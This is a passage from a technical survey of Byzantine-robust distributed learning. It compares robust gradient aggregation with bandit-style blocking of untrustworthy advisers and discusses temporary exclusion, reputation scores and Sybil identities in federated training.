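The method assumes only that the variance of the noise is bounded, which is weaker than assuming a strict limit on every gradient. It also allows different agents to be Byzantine in each round, provided they can't corrupt their stored parameters.

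The guarantee depends on how the number of adversarial agents grows with the group. If it stays fixed while more honest agents join, each agent needs fewer trajectories. If adversarial agents remain a fixed share of the group, each agent needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ trajectories to reduce the gradient norm to ε. An agent training alone with the same variance reduction needs only on the order of 1/ε³, so the theory doesn't show that joining the group is worthwhile for high accuracy.

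The experiments were more encouraging. Jordan and colleagues used 13 agents, three of them Byzantine, on the pole-balancing and landing tasks. Under all three attacks, the method learned faster than a lone agent and almost as fast as an undefended group with no attackers. One attack, in which the Byzantine agents acted at random, was a weak test on the pole task because it hardly affected even the undefended method, but it ruined that method on the landing task.

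### How close the group gets to the best policy

The guarantees so far show only that the gradient becomes small, which can also happen at a poor policy that no small change would improve. *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the difference in expected reward between the learned policy and the best possible one. This requires stronger assumptions, including that every change to the parameters noticeably affects the policy. The learned policy can still fall short of the best one by an amount that depends on how well the parameters can represent good policies.

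Each agent sends a variance-reduced gradient that uses information about the curvature of the expected reward. Trajectories therefore don't need to be reweighted, and the method avoids FedPG-BR's assumption about the weights, which Ganesh and colleagues criticise as impossible to verify. The server needs no trajectories of its own. It combines the agents' gradients with a robust rule and takes a step of predetermined length in the resulting direction.

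The analysis covers any rule whose error is at most λ times the largest distance between two honest messages. To come within ε of the best achievable reward, each agent needs a number of trajectories of order

(1/N + λ² · ln N) / ε²

apart from a factor of log(1/ε). The choice of rule makes a large difference. With 100 agents, 10 of them Byzantine, the sum in brackets is 0.24 for minimum diameter averaging, which averages the most compact group of N − f messages. But finding that group can mean searching through about 17 trillion possibilities.

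Ganesh and colleagues also call the trimmed mean optimal, and it is easy to compute. However, its λ contains a factor that grows with the number of parameters d until it reaches 2√(N − f). For a neural network with thousands of parameters, the sum in brackets is then about 20, compared with 1 for a lone agent. They claim optimality for fixed d as N grows, so the claim doesn't show a benefit for large networks and groups of ordinary size. It also relies on a lower bound that Alistarh and colleagues proved for a different class of problems. Ganesh and colleagues believe the bound carries over but do not prove it.

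The experiments tested six robust rules with ten agents, three of them Byzantine. On the pole-balancing task, all six rules reached the maximum score within 1,000 trajectories under every attack. On a second balancing task, some rules did not reach the maximum, but minimum diameter averaging always did. This rule requires the server to compare groups of agents, and with ten agents there are only 120 groups to compare.

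### Keeping a belief about who is adversarial

All of these methods evaluate reports without estimating how likely each agent is to be Byzantine. A Bayesian approach assigns each agent a hidden type, honest or Byzantine, with a starting probability for each type. Other agents then update these probabilities as they observe the agent's actions.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being Byzantine. Honest agents make the wrong move 5% of the time, and Byzantine ones 50%. One wrong move raises the probability that the agent is Byzantine to 53%, while one right move lowers it to 5.5%. Updating this probability uses the evidence more gradually than a rule that either blocks an agent or trusts it completely, and a team can act on the estimate before it is certain.

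The belief is only as accurate as the assumptions about how agents behave. A Byzantine agent might make ten right moves in a row to gain trust, and could then make three wrong ones before the others considered it more likely to be Byzantine than honest. An adversary that knows the rule can plan for this, so the team has to treat its behaviour as a strategy rather than a fixed habit.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, by Simin Li, Jun Guo and colleagues, combines hidden types with strategic behaviour. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, describe the paper as starting from a prior over the types, proving that a robust equilibrium exists, and showing that its learning method converges in the limit. Convergence in the limit does not show how long learning takes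 or how much the team loses in the meantime.

### When Byzantine agents act instead of reporting

Sun and Wang use no prior and never try to identify the Byzantine agents. In their setting, agents act together in one environment, like robots carrying the same load. A central policy assigns each agent an action, and an unknown, fixed group of agents can see the whole plan and replace their own actions. The learner sees the plan, the reward and the next situation, but not the actions the agents actually took. Filtering messages can't help, because the harm comes from the actions and the reported rewards are true.

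The aim is to find the policy with the highest reward under the worst possible replacements. The team gains nothing by randomising its actions if Byzantine agents see the plan first, but randomising can be essential if they must commit without seeing it, because it makes the plan harder to sabotage.

An adversary that holds back makes this aim impossible. Suppose the first of two agents chooses left or right, and the second is known to be Byzantine. In one possible world, the second agent can reduce the reward from 1 to 0 whenever the first goes left; in the other, whenever the first goes right. As long as the second agent does no harm, the reward is always 1 and the two worlds look identical, so the learner can't find out which direction is safe. Sun and Wang prove that any algorithm will therefore choose the dangerous direction at least half the time on average in at least one of the worlds.

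They therefore divide the loss into two parts. The first is the gap between the best reward the team could have guaranteed and the reward it actually received. For an environment with S situations, A joint actions and H steps per episode, their algorithm keeps this part to the order of H²S·√(AE) over E episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, so its average per episode tends to zero as E grows. The second part is the additional harm the Byzantine agents could have done but didn't. It is zero if they always do their worst, because the team then sees exactly what it has to guard against.

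The algorithm is far from practical. Each episode requires solving an optimisation problem for which Sun and Wang give no efficient method. A also grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with four actions each have about a million joint actions. The constants in the bound are also very large. Even with 10 situations, 10 steps and 16 joint actions, the bound is no better than the largest possible loss until the team has completed more than 350 billion episodes.

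A belief about types would not solve the problem of the restrained adversary either. In the example, the learner already knows which agent is Byzantine, but it cannot learn what that agent could do.

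## Robust aggregation and blocking compared

Robust aggregation and blocking both let honest participants gain from working together without knowing who is lying. The table compares basic robust aggregation, where a server applies a rule such as the trimmed mean to gradients, with basic blocking, where bandit agents use the 2021 blocking rule with η = 2.

| | Robust aggregation | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
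| Content of a message | A gradient, with one number per parameter | The name of one arm |
| Who can test it, and how soon | Nobody; the server can only compare it with the other messages in the round | The agent that receives it, by trying the arm in the next phase, though early tests are unreliable |
| Byzantine share allowed | Below one half, and less if honest data differ | Any share, but the benefit ends when f approaches the number of arms |
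| Needed beforehand | f or an upper limit on it, except for the medians | A rough lower limit on H, and fixed identities |
| Memory | None, or one momentum vector per worker | One number for each other agent |
| Communication | One gradient from every worker in every round | One request per phase, or 1,000 in a million choices |
| Harm done by a mistake | The server loses an honest message for one round, but may discard the same worker's message every time | An agent ignores an honest adviser from phase j to phase j² |
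| If cooperation fails | A server without data has no reliable model | The agent does about as well as it would alone, if the best arm reaches it |

Participants send far more data in robust aggregation than in blocking. A gradient for a model with a million parameters takes up 4 MB at four bytes per number. Naming one of 100 arms takes seven bits, so an agent that asks for advice 1,000 times receives less than a kilobyte. Blocklists are small too. Vial and colleagues note that an agent only has to store, for each other agent, the phase in which the latest block ends.

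### Why an honest majority matters only for aggregation

When two equally large groups send conflicting gradients, a server without data cannot test which gradient is better, so it has to rely on an honest majority. A diner whose advisers are evenly split between two restaurants, by contrast, can eat at both and compare them.

Arms are also easier to test than gradients because their average rewards don't change. If someone recommends the same arm again a thousand phases later, the agent can still use the results of its earlier trials. A gradient is correct only for the current model, so the server would have to test new gradients in every round, with enough data to detect the effect of one small step.

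If this explanation is right, a server that can test messages should not need an honest majority. FLTrust fits this prediction. Its server compares updates with its own trusted data, and the method worked on one task even when 60% of clients were malicious. Keeping records and excluding workers is not enough to remove the need for an honest majority. SafeguardSGD does both, but its server judges each worker's record by comparing it with the majority's, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues have to assume that fewer than half the workers are Byzantine.

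The same difference appears among bandit methods. In DeMABAR, agents pool reward reports instead of recommending arms, and the method assumes that fewer than half of each agent's neighbours are Byzantine. An agent could check a reported average by trying the arm itself, but a reliable check would take about as many trials as the report was meant to save. A recommendation is worth checking because testing one arm takes much less time than searching through a hundred.

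A volunteer training system complicates this explanation, because its members can test gradients exactly and it still needs an honest majority. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, consider volunteers who train one model on public data without a trusted server. In each round

1. every volunteer computes a gradient on assigned examples and publishes a hash, a short code that would reveal any later change to the gradient,
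2. the volunteers combine their gradients using centred clipping,
3. they jointly draw random numbers to choose a few validators, each of whom recomputes another volunteer's gradient,
4. if a validator reports a false gradient, all the others recompute it, and the group permanently bans either the accused or the accuser.

In tests on CIFAR-10, 7 of 16 volunteers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked. The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strong clipping and two validators per step, the model recovered from every attack tested. The validators used an eighth of the computing power.

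The method needs an honest majority for two reasons. First, validators check only a few gradients per round, so clipping has to limit the damage from the rest, and one of the convergence theorems allows only about 15% of volunteers to be Byzantine. Second, the volunteers train a single model and need a common list of members, but some offences, such as failing to send data on time, leave no proof that others can check. Gorbunov and colleagues let any volunteer remove another in such cases, but the accuser has to leave too. If 7 of 16 volunteers are Byzantine and one of them leaves with an honest one, the Byzantine share falls from 44% to 43% (6 of 14). If 9 of 16 are Byzantine, the same exchange raises their share from 56% to 57%, and they could repeat it until no honest volunteers were left.

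A bandit agent has neither problem. It can test every new arm that others recommend, and it keeps its own blocklist and chooses its own arms, so it doesn't have to agree with the other agents.

### One population under both approaches

Suppose there are 25 honest participants and f Byzantine ones. For blocking, suppose also that there are 100 arms, one best and 99 equally bad, with four sticky arms per agent and η = 2. The theorem's coefficient, which is the number of bad arms that would cause the same long-run regret, is then 3(f + 2) + 5. It is 41 for f = 10 and 86 for f = 25. From f = 30 on, the theorem's guarantee is no better than that for an agent working alone, whose coefficient is 99.

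No aggregation rule can have a κ below f/(25 − f), which is 0.67 for f = 10, 4 for f = 20 and 24 for f = 24. For f = 25, no guarantee is possible.

The 41 is an upper limit on regret, expressed as a number of arms, while 0.67 is a lower limit on the ratio between a rule's squared error and the spread of the honest messages, so the two cannot be meaningfully compared. Only the thresholds can be compared, at 25 Byzantine participants for aggregation and 30 for blocking.

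The threshold for aggregation always equals the number of honest participants, whereas the threshold for blocking depends mainly on the number of arms. With 1,000 arms and 40 sticky arms per agent, the blocking theorem still guarantees a benefit with 317 malicious agents. With 20 arms and one sticky arm per agent, it guarantees a benefit with at most three malicious agents, so in this case aggregation tolerates far more. Agents with only 20 arms need less help, because each could test every arm itself.

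Past the threshold, an aggregation rule's error has no limit, while bandit agents lose only the guaranteed long-run benefit of cooperation.

A larger η would raise the blocking threshold slightly. With η = 3, the coefficient stays below 99 for up to 35 malicious agents instead of 29, but an accidental block in phase 100 lasts until phase 1,000,000 instead of phase 10,000. Vial and colleagues suspect that regret must grow in proportion to f under any method. Malicious agents can behave honestly until late in the run, so a rule that blocked them sooner would probably block honest agents too.

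### What participants must know in advance

*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, which introduced DeMABAR, assumes that agents know what fraction of their neighbours may be Byzantine. It attributes the same assumption to earlier work, including both papers by Vial and colleagues. But their 2021 theorem holds for any number of malicious agents, and their blocking rule does not use f.

The discrepancy probably comes from the sticky sets, since agents need a lower limit on the number of honest agents to choose the sets' size. Knowing the total number of agents and that at least half are honest would be enough. The 2022 paper by Vial and colleagues similarly requires estimates of N and H/N that are correct to within a constant factor. These two papers therefore assume less than a "known fraction". DeMABAR does assume a known fraction, which it uses to decide how many reports to trim, and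 so does the server-based method of Mitra and colleagues, which uses it to set a margin of error.

The difference matters because a wrong estimate of the number of honest participants can do much more harm in aggregation than in blocking. If a trimmed mean is set to handle even one liar too few, its error has no limit. In blocking, only an overestimate of the number of honest agents is dangerous. Suppose bandit agents assume that only 10 of them are honest when 25 are. To keep the risk of missing the best arm below 1%, they would choose 37 random sticky arms each instead of 17. With 10 malicious agents, this raises the coefficient from 54 to 74, which is still better than 99.

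### Temporary exclusion in federated training

Blocks in the bandit method are temporary, but later blocks last longer. Vial and colleagues compare this with the rules of online platforms such as Stack Exchange, which suggests suspensions of 7, 30 and 365 days for successive violations. A federated server could also suspend suspicious clients instead of expelling them.

Permanent expulsion can remove many honest clients. *Exploration and Exploitation in Federated Learning to Exclude Clients with Poisoned Data* (2022) describes a test with 400 clients, 160 of which had poisoned data. The server expelled a fifth of the clients after each iteration, and after the first it expelled more clean clients than poisoned ones. By the end it had expelled all 160 poisoned clients, but also 130 of the 240 clean ones. The paper argues that some of the expelled clean clients may have had poor data.

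Several researchers have tried temporary measures. *FairEquityFL* (Islam, 2025) suspends vehicles whose effect on accuracy or loss crosses a threshold. Islam accepts that this gives clients unequal opportunities to take part. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), the server gives a client less weight for several rounds after its reported losses change abruptly. This made training more stable in the paper's test, but a client could send false updates undetected by reporting plausible losses.

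Other methods give each client a score that can recover. *DROP* (2025) adds up penalties over many rounds because a single round can be misleading. In one of its examples, malicious clients form a majority of the random sample about a third of the time, and a method that trusts the larger group would then flag the honest clients.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) has the closest equivalent to trying a recommended arm. Clients evaluate the model after each round. If it has got worse, everyone who trained in that round loses reputation and becomes less likely to be selected again. Reputations recover after successful rounds. With this method, the server does not have to judge individual updates, but it also penalises honest clients that trained alongside an attacker. If 10% of clients are attackers and every attack spoils the round, an honest client in a group of ten initially has a 61%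 chance of being in a spoiled round. In a group of 50 the chance is 99.4%, so the server learns almost nothing about any one client from a bad round.

*FedTrident* (2026), a method for vehicles that classify road conditions, also keeps a score for each client, but the server uses it to permanently exclude any client whose score falls below a minimum. The score rises after a good update and falls after a bad one, so a few false alarms are harmless. However, if it rises and falls by the same amount, an attacker can keep its score almost constant by alternating good and bad updates. The bandit rule does not have this weakness because it gives no credit for earlier good advice.

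### Obstacles to copying the bandit rule

A federated run may be too short for the bandit schedule. In a run of 5,000 rounds, if a client suspended in round j stayed out until round j², any client suspended after round 70 would be out for the rest of training. With an exponent of 1.2 instead of 2, a client suspended in round 100 could return in round 251.

Blocking could still exclude honest clients with unusual data. In the bandit setting with shared rewards, accidental blocks stop because agents eventually agree on the best arm. A hospital with unusual patients, however, may look just as suspicious after its suspension as before. If the server flagged it on every return, then with an exponent of 1.2 it would take part in only four of the last 4,900 rounds (rounds 100, 251, 759 and 2,858), the same as a persistent liar. Fixed suspensions of ten rounds would let the hospital take part in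 one round out of eleven, but the liar would too.

Suspension also doesn't undo earlier damage. A bandit agent that drops a bad arm has lost some reward, but the arm no longer affects its choices. A false gradient has already changed the model by the time the client is suspended, and later training may not correct it. *A Taxonomy and Resolution Strategy for Client-Level Disagreements in Federated Learning* (2026) therefore distinguishes "shallow" exclusion, which affects only future rounds, from "deep" exclusion, which also removes a client's past influence. Either kind can be temporary or indefinite, but deep exclusion is much harder because the server has to recalculate past rounds or make the model unlearn the client's contribution.

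### When participants can return under new names

Any form of exclusion fails if a banned participant can rejoin under a new name. An attacker may also use many names at once, which is called a Sybil attack. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that rules that ignore the past need only a limit on the number of Byzantine participants in each round, so attackers gain nothing by changing names. Blocking, by contrast, needs a limit on the number of names used during the whole run. In the population above, an attacker would need 25 names at once to defeat aggregation. With 30 names, it could remove the guaranteed benefit of blocking even if it used them one after another, because the theorem counts each name as a separate malicious agent.

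A server can try to recognise fake identities by how similar their updates are. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tests this in a simulated group of hospitals. Three robust aggregation rules failed when fake identities made up 50% or 60% of the group. A defence that gave no weight to clients with nearly identical updates kept the model almost as accurate as it was without an attack, even with 60% fakes. But this defence stopped working when each fake added its own random noise, which made the fakes' updates less alike than those of the honest hospitals. The paper's remedy is to verify every institution's identity before it joins.

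Anonymous volunteers can't easily be vetted this way, so some systems make new identities harder to create or give them less influence. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) gives every newcomer a reputation of 0.5 and weights votes on new models by reputation. In its experiments, this weighting worked better than requiring five seconds of computation per identity. Neither measure would stop a determined attacker on its own. An attacker could outvote 25 established participants with reputations of 1 by creating 51 new identities, which would take one processor just over four minutes at five seconds each.

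Gorbunov and colleagues require much more work from newcomers, who must compute gradients over many consecutive rounds. The group doesn't use these gradients in training until randomly chosen validators have approved a set number of them. An attacker with one machine gains little by dividing its time between two names. If it computes half of the gradients for each name and makes up the rest, each name has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten checks. An attacker's influence is therefore roughly proportional to its computing power, however many names it uses.

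A banned attacker can earn trust again and resume its attack. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore recommend a trial period long enough for the model to recover first. In their experiments with almost half the volunteers Byzantine, a trial period of a tenth of the total training time would have been more than three times as long as the longest recovery. They present the scheme as a heuristic, without a proof that training converges. It also works only with public data, because validators must repeat the newcomer's calculations, so a hospital with private patient records could not prove its honesty this way.
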